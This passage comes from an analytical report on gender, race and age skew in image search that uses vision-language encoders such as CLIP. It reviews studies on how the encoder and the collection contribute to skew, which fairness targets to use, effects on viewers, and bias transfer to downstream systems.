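Two other features of the design affect how well the result applies to a real search engine. First, the 1,000 portraits per group are far from independent, because they are blends of roughly 100 people and each person appears in about 20 of them. Second, 500 results is a very long list. When the collection is the 900 scenes, the list includes more than half of them, so the mean valence of the "top" results is a rather coarse measure.

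### Do some groups and larger models show a stronger link?

BLIP-2 showed the most striking difference between groups, with a correlation of 0.86 when the query named Black women and 0.53 when it named White women. Ghate and colleagues suggest that writers usually mention a woman's race only if she isn't White, so "Black women" is a distinct category in the training data while White women appear simply as "women". This is plausible, but the figures come from the baseline in which a search counts as correct if it returns the group named in the query. They show how reliably the association score predicts the results of such a search and don't measure prejudice.

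The phrases are also uneven across races. The twelve race words for White people include "englishman" and "englishmen", while the lists for Black and Asian people have no words for men. Because the study combined every race word with every gender word, a sixth of the phrases for White women contain a word for men.

The order changes in the experiment that uses group names to retrieve pleasant or unpleasant scenes. In that experiment, BLIP-2's correlation was 0.86 for White women, 0.53 for Black men and 0.51 for Asian men. Ghate and colleagues attribute the low values to under-representation, noting that the phrases "Black men" and "Asian men" are rare in Google's collection of digitised books. But these encoders didn't learn from those books, and explaining one group's result by rarity and another's by distinctness could fit almost any pattern. The safest conclusion is that the correlations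 vary for reasons nobody has tested.

Ghate and colleagues also conclude that larger and better models pass on more bias. They base this on two sizes of CLIP, with about 150 million and 430 million parameters. In one baseline the correlation was 0.80 for the smaller model and up to 0.88 for the larger, and for portraits of White women it rose from 0.78 to 0.88. Two models can't establish a trend, and BLIP-2, the study's third model, has some of the lowest correlations. A better encoder may also represent valence with less noise, which would raise the correlation even if the difference between groups stayed the same or shrank.

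The paper cites the study of 131 CLIP models in support, but that study found no significant effect of model size. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) also identifies the source of the training data as the key determinant.

Evidence from many more models suggests that size makes little difference either way, at least for accuracy. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 public models. The rank correlation between size and performance was 0.68 on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition. It fell to 0.48 on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with one misleading cue, and to 0.05 on UrbanCars, which has several. The size and quality of the training data were more consistently related to accuracy for the worst-served group. None of these tests involves searching for people, so the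 results don't contradict Ghate and colleagues, but they make it less likely that bigger models are more biased in general.

### From an association to a share of the results

A rank correlation leaves open how large a skew a given association produces. A simple calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose that half of a collection shows men and half shows women, and that the similarity scores of each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. The men's share of the results then depends on the standardised gap in their favour and on how small a part of the collection the search returns:

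| Standardised gap | Top half | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 59% | 63% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 71% | 80% | 85% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 87% | 95% | 97% |

With a gap of 0.5, the two curves overlap heavily, and a randomly chosen man outscores a randomly chosen woman only about 64% of the time. But men take 85 of the top 100 places in a collection of 100,000. The same encoder would look much more biased in a large photo library than in a small test set, even with the same query and mix of people.

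Real scores may not follow a bell curve, especially the few highest, and their spread may differ between groups. An association test can suggest which group the results will favor, but to measure by how much, an operator has to count the people from each group in the results.

### Who appears in the results for neutral queries?

Wang and colleagues measured gender bias in the original CLIP's search results in 2021. They took their queries from the human-written captions of two sets of photographs, Flickr30K and MS-COCO, and removed or replaced every gendered word, so that "a man with a red helmet" became "a person with a red helmet". For each query, they calculated the normalised difference between the numbers of images of men and women in the top ten, then averaged it over all queries. The average was 0.36 on Flickr30K, 0.26 on MS-COCO test sets of 1,000 images and 0.21 on the full 5,000.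 These values correspond to about 68%, 63% and 61% men among the pictures that show a single gender.

SCAN, an older model trained on these photo sets rather than on the wider web, did no better, with values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25. A skew of this size therefore does not require web-scale pretraining.

For CLIP on Flickr30K, the measure rises from 0.12 for the first result alone to 0.36 for the top ten. At least part of this rise occurs because a list with no single-gender picture counts as zero, which happens often with one result and rarely with ten. Relatedly, Wang and colleagues recommend using the top ten because the measure is unstable for shorter lists.

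The numbers don't separate the encoder's contribution from the collection's. Every query began as the caption of a real photograph, and if that photograph shows a man, a perfect search engine would return it. The gender labels also come from captions. A photograph counts as male if at least one of its five captions has a masculine word and none has a feminine one, so a photograph of a man isn't counted if all five captions call him "a person".

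Wang and colleagues' separate test of occupations shows how far an encoder's associations can differ from its search results. Of the 18 occupations they display, ten have a higher mean similarity for pictures of women, including "chief executive officer", "software developer" and "chemist". Judging by these scores alone, one might expect CLIP's results to favour women. The two tests use different queries and pictures, so they aren't strictly comparable. All the pictures in the occupation test also came from a search for that occupation, and the scores may partly reflect which pictures look most typical of it, for instance because they show a laboratory.

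### So-B-IT: 374 words and a balanced set of faces

Searching a collection with equal numbers from each group keeps unequal group sizes from skewing the results. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched FairFace, a set of 108,501 face photographs roughly balanced by gender and across seven racial groups. Their queries came from So-B-IT, a list of 374 words in ten categories: appearance, behaviour, education and employment, crime and justice, health, geography and media, politics, religion, occupation, and general stereotypes. They took the words from earlier tests and from suggestions by the language model GPT-3.5, keeping about 40% of the model's suggestions.

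They put each word into a short caption, such as "a photo of a/an [adjective] person", and retrieved the 100 nearest faces. They summarised each list with normalised entropy, which is 1 if all groups have equal shares and 0 if only one group appears. A list of 80 men and 20 women scores 0.72. They also calculated the standardised gap between each group and everyone else, with the spread taken over all the faces.

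Hamidieh and colleagues tested four encoders. For gender, occupation words produced the most skewed lists by a large margin. For race, the most skewed lists came from the religion, politics and education categories. OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-2B, was the least skewed of the four by race and the most skewed by gender, so a ranking of encoders by bias depends on which attribute the auditor measures.

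DebiasCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to reduce gender bias, had the least gender skew but the most racial skew. Hamidieh and colleagues take this as a sign that correcting one bias can worsen another. But their comparison model, OpenAI's CLIP, has a slightly different architecture (B/32 instead of B/16), so the correction may not be the only cause.

The word "terrorist", for example, had a standardised gap of 1.05 for Middle Eastern people in OpenCLIP. Under the bell-curve assumption, with a gap that large, a group that makes up a seventh of the collection would fill nearly nine tenths of the top 100. Hamidieh and colleagues report that CLIP returned mostly Middle Eastern men for this word. For "homemaker", more than half of the faces returned were of Indian women, who would make up about 7% of a random selection. Checking gender and race separately would have missed that combination.

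OpenCLIP returned few Black or Latino people for almost any of the words about behaviour, flattering or not. Tagging or search based on these words would seldom include them, a harm that a test for negative stereotypes alone would not detect.

Not every skew in the audit is a fault. The occupation words with the largest gaps were "delivery man", in favour of men, and "princess", in favour of women. Both specify a gender, and an encoder that ignored it would be worse at search. The averages for the occupation category include such words, so they overstate the bias somewhat. "Ambitious" and "bossy" don't specify a gender, so their gaps of 0.53 in favour of men and 0.60 in favour of women do reflect bias.

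Hamidieh and colleagues go too far in arguing that, since each picture contains only a face, the associations must come from the model alone. FairFace consists of ordinary Flickr photographs, and even a close crop can show glasses, a collar, make-up or a smile. If the White men in the set wear suits more often than others do, they will rank higher for "CEO" partly because of the suits. The Chicago portraits avoid this with identical clothes and backgrounds, but look like nothing in a normal photo library. FairFace's labels also came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so the groups are again perceived ones.

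The audit included a small check of captions in LAION-400M. Among captions with a gendered pronoun, 74% of those containing "CEO" had a male pronoun, and 69% of those containing "nurse" had a female one. The direction matches OpenCLIP's results, although this OpenCLIP model was trained on the larger LAION-2B.

### Do the results change with the language of the query?

All of these queries were in English. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) audited four multilingual encoders (M-CLIP, NLLB-CLIP, CAPIVARA-CLIP and SigLIP 2) in ten languages. They used balanced subsets of FairFace and PATA, another set of labelled faces. The prompts concerned crime and two stereotype dimensions from social psychology, communion (with words such as "trustworthy") and agency (with words such as "powerful").

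Two of these models, M-CLIP and NLLB-CLIP, keep the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP unchanged and replace only the text encoder. A photo library could therefore keep its stored image vectors and accept queries in Hindi or Finnish. Any difference in skew between languages would come entirely from where the new text encoder places the query.

According to Al Sahili and colleagues, every multilingual model had more gender skew than its English-only counterpart. CAPIVARA-CLIP was built for languages with little training text, and it was most biased in those languages. NLLB-CLIP and SigLIP 2, which use one text encoder for all languages, carried English gender stereotypes into languages without grammatical gender, while models with more loosely connected encoders mostly did not. Every type of bias increased in languages with strong grammatical gender. SigLIP 2 reduced the agency and communion stereotypes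 but kept its English associations with crime, and strengthened them in Xhosa.

These findings concern associations rather than results. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered the first three models, Al Sahili and colleagues define a measure called "max skew". Despite its name, it differs from MaxSkew@k and involves no list of top results. It takes the mean similarity p of each group to a prompt and calculates the relative difference:

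Skew(A, B) = max( |p_A − p_B| / |p_B| , |p_B − p_A| / |p_A| )

A ratio of cosines is a poor measure of bias because it depends on how close the values are to zero. Means of 0.22 and 0.20 give a skew of 0.1, while means of 0.03 and 0.01 give a skew of 2, though the gap is 0.02 in both cases. For NLLB-CLIP in Finnish, the paper reports a racial skew of 17.27 on crime. The skew can be that high only if one of the mean cosines is almost zero, so it isn't evidence of an enormous bias.

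The earlier version is also inconsistent. Its text gives NLLB-CLIP's gender skew on crime in English as 2.58, eleven times that of a CLIP baseline, but its tables give 0.07, below every baseline. The language model o3 translated the prompts, and the team checked only a few of the translations, so the effects of an awkward translation could be mistaken for encoder bias, especially in Xhosa.

The claim that one encoder can behave differently across languages is credible, and shared text encoders are a plausible explanation. The effect sizes and the claim that every multilingual model is worse need replication using counts of who appears in the search results.

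### What about newer encoders?

Most measurements of actual result lists come from CLIP, often in the versions that OpenAI released in 2021. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) repeats Wang and colleagues' neutral-caption test on two of these versions, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, and on another model, XVLM. It retrieves 100 of 1,000 Flickr30K images and uses the groups' shares of the dataset as the target. Its skew measure takes the largest absolute log ratio, so an under-represented group can determine the score. If the target were equal shares, eight men and two women would score 0.92 instead of the 0.47 that MaxSkew@k gives, so the two measures' values aren't directly comparable.

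*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) also uses variants of CLIP for its retrieval test, with neutral prompts and a gender-balanced set of images. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) runs its search test, MaxSkew@1000 on FairFace, only on variants of CLIP. It also includes two newer kinds of model that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2, but tests them through their answers.

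Two sets of association results exist for SigLIP 2, Google's own and the multilingual audit's, but neither includes a count of the people in search results. Embedding models built on large multimodal models, which turn a question-answering model into an encoder for search, seem to have had no published test of this kind. Results from older encoders can't replace these tests, because encoders trained on different data have different associations. An operator who has switched to one of these models would have to run the neutral queries on their own collection and count the people in the results.

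## How much of the skew comes from the collection, and what share would be fair?

Few real collections are as balanced as FairFace, so a skew in search results can come from the collection as well as from the encoder. To see how much each contributes, we can start with a calculation in which both are known.

### Why a small gap in scores grows at the top of a list

Suppose again that men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, with a standardised gap of 0.2 in men's favour. At a score t, measured in standard deviations above the women's mean, the men's curve is higher than the women's by a factor of

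exp(0.2t − 0.02)

The factor is 1 halfway between the two means and rises to 1.2 at t = 1, 1.5 at t = 2 and 1.8 at t = 3. A search returns only the highest-scoring items, where the men's advantage is largest.

In a collection that is half men and half women, the top 1% begins at about t = 2.44. Some 1.26% of the men's pictures and 0.74% of the women's clear that cut-off, so men fill 1.26 / (1.26 + 0.74) = 63% of the places. If men make up 70% of the collection, the cut-off rises slightly, and 1.14% of the men's pictures and 0.66% of the women's clear it. Men then fill (0.7 × 1.14) / (0.7 × 1.14 + 0.3 × 0.66) = 80% of the places. Other cases work the same way:

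| Men in the collection | Men in the top half | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 38% | 42% | 46% |
| 50% | 54% | 59% | 63% | 66% |
| 70% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 82% |

The gap and the collection each multiply the odds that a retrieved image shows a man. For the top 1%, starting from an even split, the gap multiplies the odds by about 1.7 and the collection by 2.3, which gives 4 to 1. The effects don't add up in percentage points, since the gap alone adds 13 points and the collection alone adds 20, but together they add 30. On a logarithmic scale, the collection accounts for about three fifths of this skew. With a gap of 0.5, close to the one OpenCLIP showed for "ambitious", the encoder would contribute more than the collection.

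These figures are illustrative and assume a large collection, bell curves, and that every picture competes for the query. The last assumption is unrealistic because a search for "a pilot" mostly ranks pictures of pilots against one another. A photo library could be half women overall and still hold nine male pilots for every female one. The relevant mix is the one among pictures that fit the query, which an operator can't work out from the totals.

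Kong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) observed both effects in real scores in *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval*. They ranked images by CLIP's similarity to "engineer" and divided the ranking into groups of about 30. The surplus of men grew towards the top. When they removed the parts of the vectors most closely tied to gender, the link between score and gender almost disappeared, but men still outnumbered women at every level of the ranking.

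The team repeated this for 45 occupations. After the correction, the normalised difference in the top 100 mostly clustered around 0.4, or about 70 men and 30 women. Kong and colleagues attribute the remaining skew mainly to the collection. The clustering supports this explanation, since a collection with too many men would skew the results for every occupation towards men.

### What happens when only the collection changes?

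Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval*. They kept each encoder fixed and changed the mix of people in the photographs it searched. The photographs came from MS-COCO, with labels from earlier research. Of the 10,923 labelled male or female, 71% were male. From these, they built collections of 3,000 in which men made up 30%, 50% or 70%. They did the same for skin tone, but only 683 of 6,577 photographs were labelled "dark-skinned", so those collections held only 975 photographs.

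Each test used 500 captions of the photographs as queries, half from each group, and the team repeated it with three random samples. Most earlier studies used neutral queries, but Lazzaro and colleagues wanted to include queries that name a group, such as "a woman driving". They therefore assigned each caption to the group of the person in its photograph, whether or not the caption mentions that group. Many captions in the gender test include "man" or "woman", but those in the skin-tone test seldom mention skin tone.

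Their main measure of who appears is the attribute-match rate, the share of the top results that belong to the same group as the query. They report the difference between the two groups' rates. Let m be men's share of the results for captions about men, and w men's share for captions about women. The match rates are m and 1 − w, so the difference is

m − (1 − w) = m + w − 1 = 2 × (men's average share) − 1

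Because half the queries come from each group, this is the normalised difference between men and women, averaged over all queries. It can therefore be converted into shares of the top five results:

| Group's share of the collection | Men, CLIP | Men, BLIP-2 | Dark-skinned people, CLIP | Dark-skinned people, BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 41% | 36% | 37% |
| 50% | 48% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
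| 70% | 58% | 56% | 67% | 66% |

When the share of men in the collection rose by 40 points, their share of the results from CLIP ViT-B/16 rose by about 20. For skin tone, a 40-point change in the collection moved the results by 31 points. The difference makes sense, because a caption that says "woman" retrieves pictures of women even when they are scarce, while a caption that doesn't mention skin tone gives the encoder no such guidance. The results also shift less than the collection partly because of the design, in which the photograph that a caption describes always belongs to the right group.

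When the collection was balanced, the results were nearly balanced too. The collection mattered far more than the encoder on this test, but the test isn't well suited to finding an encoder's stereotypes, because captions that name a gender leave little room for them. The collections were also balanced only in total. If most of the skateboarders in them are men, the candidates for a skateboarding query are still skewed, and apparent encoder bias may come from the photographs.

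CLIP's match rates differed by 23.6 points in women's favour when women were the majority, but by only 15.1 points in men's favour when men were. Lazzaro and colleagues also conclude that the models are more sensitive to a surplus of women than to a surplus of men. A constant lean towards women is a simpler explanation. CLIP favoured women by 3.7 points in the balanced collection, and a constant lean of about 4 points, combined with a collection effect of about 19 points in either direction, gives differences of 23 and 15. The same calculation works to within a point for the other three CLIP-based models, so the data give no reason to think that the models react differently to the two kinds of surplus.

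When the collection held fewer women, they got fewer places in the results but a larger lead in accuracy. CLIP ranked the right photograph among the top five for about 53% of captions in the gender test, whatever the mix of men and women. In the balanced collection, it did so 3.3 percentage points more often for captions about women than for captions about men. When men made up 70% of the collection, the gap grew to 11.3 points. Lazzaro and colleagues explain that each photograph of a woman then competes with fewer similar ones, because the collection has 900 pictures of women instead of 1,500. An operator who checked only accuracy would think that the mostly male collection favoured women.

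CLIP was more accurate for light-skinned people in all three collections, by 7.2 points in the balanced one. BLIP-2 was much more accurate than CLIP overall and had smaller accuracy gaps, but the table shows that the makeup of its results followed that of the collection nearly as closely. A more accurate encoder therefore doesn't correct for a skewed collection, and in this test neither did retraining one for fairness. A version of CLIP that other researchers had trained to reduce gender bias returned only about 45% men from the balanced collection, and 34% from the one that was 30% men.

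Lazzaro and colleagues also found that someone who can add images to a collection can skew its results on purpose.

Outsiders can't count a web search engine's collection, so the causes of skew are harder to separate. For *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", in August 2020. Men made up about 57% of the faces on average, and 62% of the categories they could compare with text leaned male. Guilbeault told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the supply of images doesn't explain the bias, because every occupation they studied had ample pictures of both women and men. Pictures of men could still outnumber those of women, though, and he also says that more images of men exist online. A search that ignored gender completely would pass that surplus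 on.

### Which share should the results match?

Whether a list of results is skewed depends on the target shares it is compared with. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compares several options for search engines, including matching an occupation's real gender ratio and showing equal numbers of women and men, but doesn't recommend one. An operator can also aim to match the shares in the collection, or whatever the query asks for.

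Kong and colleagues argue for equal shares. An equal split doesn't depend on the collection, so unlike a target based on the collection, it doesn't reproduce any bias in how people gathered the pictures. It also requires no statistics about the world, and it stops a search engine from suggesting that a job belongs to one gender. However, it makes results less relevant when one group has few suitable pictures. It also becomes impractical with many groups, since ten results can't be divided equally among the seven racial groups in FairFace.

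Even "equal shares" needs a precise definition. Kong and colleagues define it as equality on average over all neutral queries. All-male and all-female lists can meet this definition by cancelling out, as they can in Wang and colleagues' signed average. Kong and colleagues' own bias score would then be at its maximum, because it takes the absolute difference for each list, so they are wrong to say that the definition implies zero expected bias.

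Matching real-world shares has a different appeal, because a search for an occupation would then give an accurate impression of who does it. Existing results are often close to this target. Kay and colleagues compared Google's top 100 images for 45 occupations with US labour statistics. For an occupation that is half women, they estimate that about 44% of the pictures show women, with an uncertainty range of 39% to 48%. They also found weaker evidence that results exaggerate the majority in each occupation (p = 0.06). Guilbeault and colleagues matched 685 occupations to the census. On average across these occupations, men made up about 54% of the workers in the census and 57.5% of the people in Google's images.

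Choosing which part of the world to match is difficult. *Fairness in Image Search* (Dash, 2023) reports that 11% of the top 100 results for "CEO" showed women, while women were 27% of US chief executives. It also cites a count of 30 women among the heads of S&P 500 companies, or 6%. The results therefore show too few women compared with all US chief executives, but almost twice the share found among S&P 500 heads. A photo library with users in many countries would also have to choose a country. And matching today's workforce means reproducing any discrimination that shaped it.

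Rohrbach and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with political searches. Women made up well below half of the people in Google's image results, but the researchers call the evidence of underrepresentation mixed, because the results look much less skewed when compared with women's share of political office.

The collection's own shares are the natural target for an archive, because its users may want to know what it contains. They are also the most useful target for finding out how much skew the encoder adds. For example, if women are 20% of the matching pictures but 10% of the top results, the ranking has halved their share. Lazzaro and colleagues object that operators rarely know the make-up of their collections, and that users deserve fair results even from a skewed collection. The second objection is about which results to show users, so it doesn't count against using this target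 to audit an encoder.

Finally, an equal split would be wrong for queries that name a group, since somebody who searches for "a woman driving" wants pictures of women. The gap in accuracy between groups is more relevant for such queries, which is why Lazzaro and colleagues measured it separately. They warn that removing gender from the vectors to correct bias may worsen the results of these searches.

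The results for "CEO" show how much depends on the choice. Suppose that 11 of 100 pictures show women and the other 89 show men, and compare them with a second list that has 27 women. If women also appear in 11% of the collection's pictures of chief executives, which is an assumption for this example, the values of MaxSkew@100 are:

| Target for women | List with 11 women | List with 27 women |
|---|---|---|
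| Equal shares, 50% | 0.58, too many men | 0.38, too many men |
| Share of US chief executives, 27% | 0.20, too many men | 0 |
| Share of the collection, 11% | 0 | 0.90, too many women |

Each list matches one target exactly and misses the other two. The second list has too many men for one of the targets it misses and too many women for the other. For the query "a female CEO", the lists contain 89 and 73 wrong results, but MaxSkew@100 can't measure this because the target for men would be zero.

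The two targets, equal shares and real-world shares, sometimes agree. Dash reports that women made up 64% of the results for "telemarketer", an occupation split about evenly, so women are overrepresented by either target. (The 64% figure comes from the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), which dates its searches to July 2013.) The agreement is even clearer for the query "person", since about half of all people are women.

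Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in the main local language of 37 countries and repeated the test in 52 countries three months later. Men made up about 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey, about half in Iceland and Finland, and about 30% in Belgium. Countries with more gender inequality tended to have more men in their results, a relationship that accounts for about a quarter of the variation between countries in the second test. The results were rather unstable, with a correlation of 0.60 between the two tests for the 30 countries in both.

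### Do skewed results affect the people who see them?

The choice between these targets matters more if the people shown in search results influence what viewers believe. Kay and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants first estimated what percentage of people in various US occupations were women. Their estimates were quite accurate, accounting for about 72% of the variation in the real figures. Two weeks later, they saw search results with a gender mix the team had altered, and immediately gave new estimates.

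The new estimates followed this equation, with all shares between 0 and 1:

new estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × old estimate + 0.070 × women's share of the results

Kay and colleagues' coefficient means that replacing a list of only men with a list of only women would raise the estimate by seven percentage points. They summarise this as a shift of about 7%, and Dash repeats that search results changed people's perceptions by 7%. These summaries are easy to misread, because raising women's share of the "CEO" results from 11% to 27% would raise the estimate by only about one point. The effect is statistically clear (p < 0.01) but small for a single search. Kay and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure could have a larger effect, as research on television predicts, but they didn't test this.

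Vlasceanu and Amodio found much larger effects for occupations that most people know nothing about. They showed 130 Americans image results for "chandler", "draper", "peruker" and "lapidary", with either nine men to one woman or equal numbers. Before seeing the pictures, participants tended to expect a man in each job. Afterwards, the probability that they picked a woman as the more likely member of the profession was 58% with balanced results and 31% with mostly men. Participants then chose between a male and a female candidate for the job. Balanced results raised the probability of choosing the woman by about 25 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 33.

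Two further experiments, with 137 and 128 participants, compared results that were 90% men with results that were 70% women. Participants' expectations shifted towards the gender they saw more often, and those who saw mostly women were more likely to hire a woman.

These effects are probably larger than those in ordinary searches. Someone who knows nothing about perukers, who made wigs, beyond a list of ten pictures can reasonably use it to guess who does the job. Participants also had no real stake in whom they hired. In Kay's experiment, by contrast, people already had fairly accurate beliefs about the occupations, and their answers depended mostly on those beliefs. Together, the two studies suggest that skewed results matter most for subjects that viewers know little about.

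Guilbeault and colleagues ran a larger preregistered experiment, which 423 people from a nationally representative US sample completed. Each person rated the gender they associated with each of 22 occupations, drawn from a list of 54, on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). One group searched Google Images for each occupation and uploaded a picture, while another searched Google News and uploaded a text. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars.

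The uploaded pictures were far more gendered than the texts, by 0.42 on average. The image group's beliefs were also more strongly gendered than those of either other group, by 0.06, or 3% of the scale's length. Beliefs in the text and control groups hardly differed. For some occupations the effect was much larger. The rating of "model" was −0.32 after reading texts and −0.62 after looking at images.

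The team also gave participants an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with the liberal arts. Scores were higher in the image group than in the control group, but the difference between the image and text groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). Guilbeault and colleagues call these results suggestive, partly because implicit scores were less stable across their studies than stated beliefs.

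This experiment replicated the result of an earlier one by the same team with nearly the same design. But it compares images with text, while choosing a target requires comparing skewed images with less skewed ones. Participants also picked the pictures themselves, so their expectations may have influenced what they uploaded. The experiments by Kay and colleagues and by Vlasceanu and Amodio are better evidence for the effect of changing the mix in a list of results.

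Equal shares may also make the results seem lower in quality to viewers. In another experiment, Kay and colleagues showed people sets of eight pictures for an occupation, ranging from all men to all women. Participants chose one picture for an imaginary business presentation and rated how well the set matched the search term. They preferred pictures of the occupation's majority gender and gave higher ratings to sets with more of those pictures. For occupations with equal numbers of women and men, the team found no significant preference for either gender.

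Counting men and women leaves out how the pictures portray them. Raters in Kay and colleagues' study found pictures of an occupation's minority gender slightly less professional and more inappropriate. The team calls this the "sexy construction worker problem", after the sexualised caricatures that Google returned for women in that job. An operator who moved such pictures up the list would improve the gender balance of the results but worsen the portrayal of women.

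Age can be skewed in the same way. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan (2025) found in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* that women look younger than men in Google's images of occupations and social roles, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. In a preregistered experiment with 459 people, searching for images of occupations strengthened participants' association of women with younger ages and affected whom they preferred to hire. A list of results could meet a gender target, such as equal numbers of women and men, and still show young women alongside older men.

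## Does the bias survive when further layers are trained on the encoder?

Sarridis and colleagues point out that search with a frozen encoder involves no task-specific training that could correct the encoder's biases. Many other products also keep the encoder frozen but train further layers on its output, for example to describe pictures or predict what a customer will click on. This training could weaken the encoder's bias, preserve it or make it worse. Researchers call the passage of bias from a pretrained model to the finished system "bias transfer".

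According to a review by Ramos and colleagues, earlier experiments found less transfer of bias than one might expect. Steed and colleagues (2022) found that in text models, bias in the fine-tuning data mattered more than bias in the pretrained model. Cabello and colleagues (2023) found no effect of pretraining bias in models that combine images and text. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) did find transfer in image models, but only when the fine-tuning data were scarce or biased. These studies fine-tuned the pretrained models, which normally changes their weights, so they provide little evidence about encoders that stay frozen.

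### Ten CLIP models joined to one language model

Ramos and colleagues tested frozen encoders. From a suite of 29 CLIP models, they chose ten with similar general accuracy (60 to 65%) but different levels of bias. They joined each one to Phi-3, a small Microsoft language model that they also kept frozen. They trained only the connector, a two-layer network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process. They trained it first on captions for 558,000 images and then on questions and answers about pictures. The data and settings were the same for all ten models, so only the encoder differed.

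For each encoder, the team measured bias before training with MaxSkew@1000 on FairFace and with differences in recall between groups on two sets of captioned photographs. After training, they measured how much the quality of the system's answers and captions differed between groups, and how strongly the wording depended on the gender or skin tone of the person shown. They paired the measures in different ways and calculated 28 rank correlations, each across the ten models.

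None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and most were weak. The highest, 0.61 (p = 0.06), was between two related but different attributes, ethnicity bias before training and skin-tone bias afterwards. Ramos and colleagues also checked whether an encoder and the finished system built on it served the same group better. For gender and skin tone, they found no consistent relationship in either direction.

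They explain this by the fact that all ten connectors have to produce vectors that suit the same frozen language model. With enough training, the connectors should therefore end up producing similar vectors, whatever encoder they started from. To test this, the team calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of images in a dataset with each model, then compared the models' lists of similarities. The average similarity between two models' lists rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after it, and the standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003. If this explanation is right, the small differences in bias that remain between the finished systems are mostly noise.

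### How much can ten models show?

With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would find no significant correlation more than two-thirds of the time, so a single non-significant result is weak evidence against transfer.

The 28 results together are more informative. If all the true correlations were 0.5, about eight should have been significant. If all were zero and the tests were independent, the smallest p-value would be about 0.03 on average, so the smallest observed, 0.06, is no better than chance would produce. But the tests aren't independent, because they all use the same ten models, and an unlucky choice of models could have hidden transfer in many tests at once. The experiment makes strong, general transfer unlikely for this kind of system, but it can't rule out a moderate effect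 on particular measures.

The team may also have missed a link between bias in the encoders and bias in the finished systems because it tested them partly on different pictures. Ramos and colleagues themselves found that a model's bias varies between clusters of images, so two measurements of the same unchanged encoder could disagree.

The evidence for convergence is weaker than it looks, because the comparison can give a high value even when two models disagree. Suppose that one model gives three pairs of images similarities of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94, and another gives the same pairs 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90. The models rank the pairs in opposite orders, but the cosine similarity of their lists is 0.999. If the connectors moved all images closer together, the measure would rise even if the models agreed no better than before. Subtracting each list's mean first would avoid this problem.

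A more basic limitation is that a correlation across models shows whether differences in bias survive, not whether bias itself does. Suppose all ten encoders associate nursing with women to some degree, and training brings them all to the same level. The correlation would then be zero, but every system would still have the bias. Some of it could come from the encoders, some from the language model and some from the connector's training data. Ramos and colleagues conclude that pretraining bias is "largely irrelevant" to bias in the finished system. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that choosing the least biased of these ten encoders wouldn't reliably have given the least biased system.

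Finished systems can be biased. *Melange* (2026) tested 23 open multimodal language models on 12,640 scenarios, each presented once as text and once as generated images. Fairness was 0.291 lower on average with images, on the benchmark's own scale. The drop depended on the model family, not just model size. These results don't show that the image encoders are responsible, since a model may also misread a picture or have learned the bias in later training.

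### Why search gives a different answer

These weak correlations and the average of 0.83 that Ghate and colleagues found between association scores and search results can both be right, because the two studies correlate different things. Ghate and colleagues compared items within one encoder, using the same similarities throughout. Ramos and colleagues compared whole models, and between the two measurements they added a trained connector, a language model and a new task. Their connector also takes the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer, while a search engine stores the final embeddings. Ghate and colleagues' result is therefore the relevant one for search with a frozen encoder.

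Neither study covers a third kind of system, in which an operator trains a layer on frozen vectors and then uses the new vectors for ranking. A simple calculation shows what could happen. Suppose that perceived gender lies along a single direction in the embedding space, and that the new layer multiplies this direction by a factor a and leaves the rest alone. If the layer processes both the query vector c and the image vector v, and the system scores them by their dot product, the part of the score due to gender changes as follows:

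before: c_g · v_g

after: a² · c_g · v_g

Here c_g and v_g are the components of the two vectors along the gender direction. Halving both cuts gender's contribution to the score to a quarter, and doubling both quadruples it. Whether a further layer shrinks or enlarges these components depends on its training objective. If gender helps to predict clicks, training on clicks favours keeping or enlarging them. Such a system also has no frozen language model to pull different encoders towards the same vectors, so Ramos and colleagues' explanation for weak transfer doesn't apply.

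Unless a is zero, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the vectors) could still predict gender from them. Information about a group can therefore remain in the vectors even when it no longer affects the ranking much.

### Can a recommender's vectors reveal who the user is?

Recommenders are the most common systems that train on top of frozen features. A typical recommender learns a vector for each user and each item, and ranks items by the dot product of the user's vector and the item's. Many also use pretrained encoders to extract features from each item's pictures and text, which helps when few people have clicked on the item.

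Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Fair Representation Learning for Multimodal Recommendation*, studied whether such systems reveal users' sensitive attributes. They used two datasets:

- **MovieLens** has about a million interactions between 6,040 users and 3,706 films. The features come from posters, plot summaries and the sound of trailers, and the dataset records each user's gender, age group and occupation.
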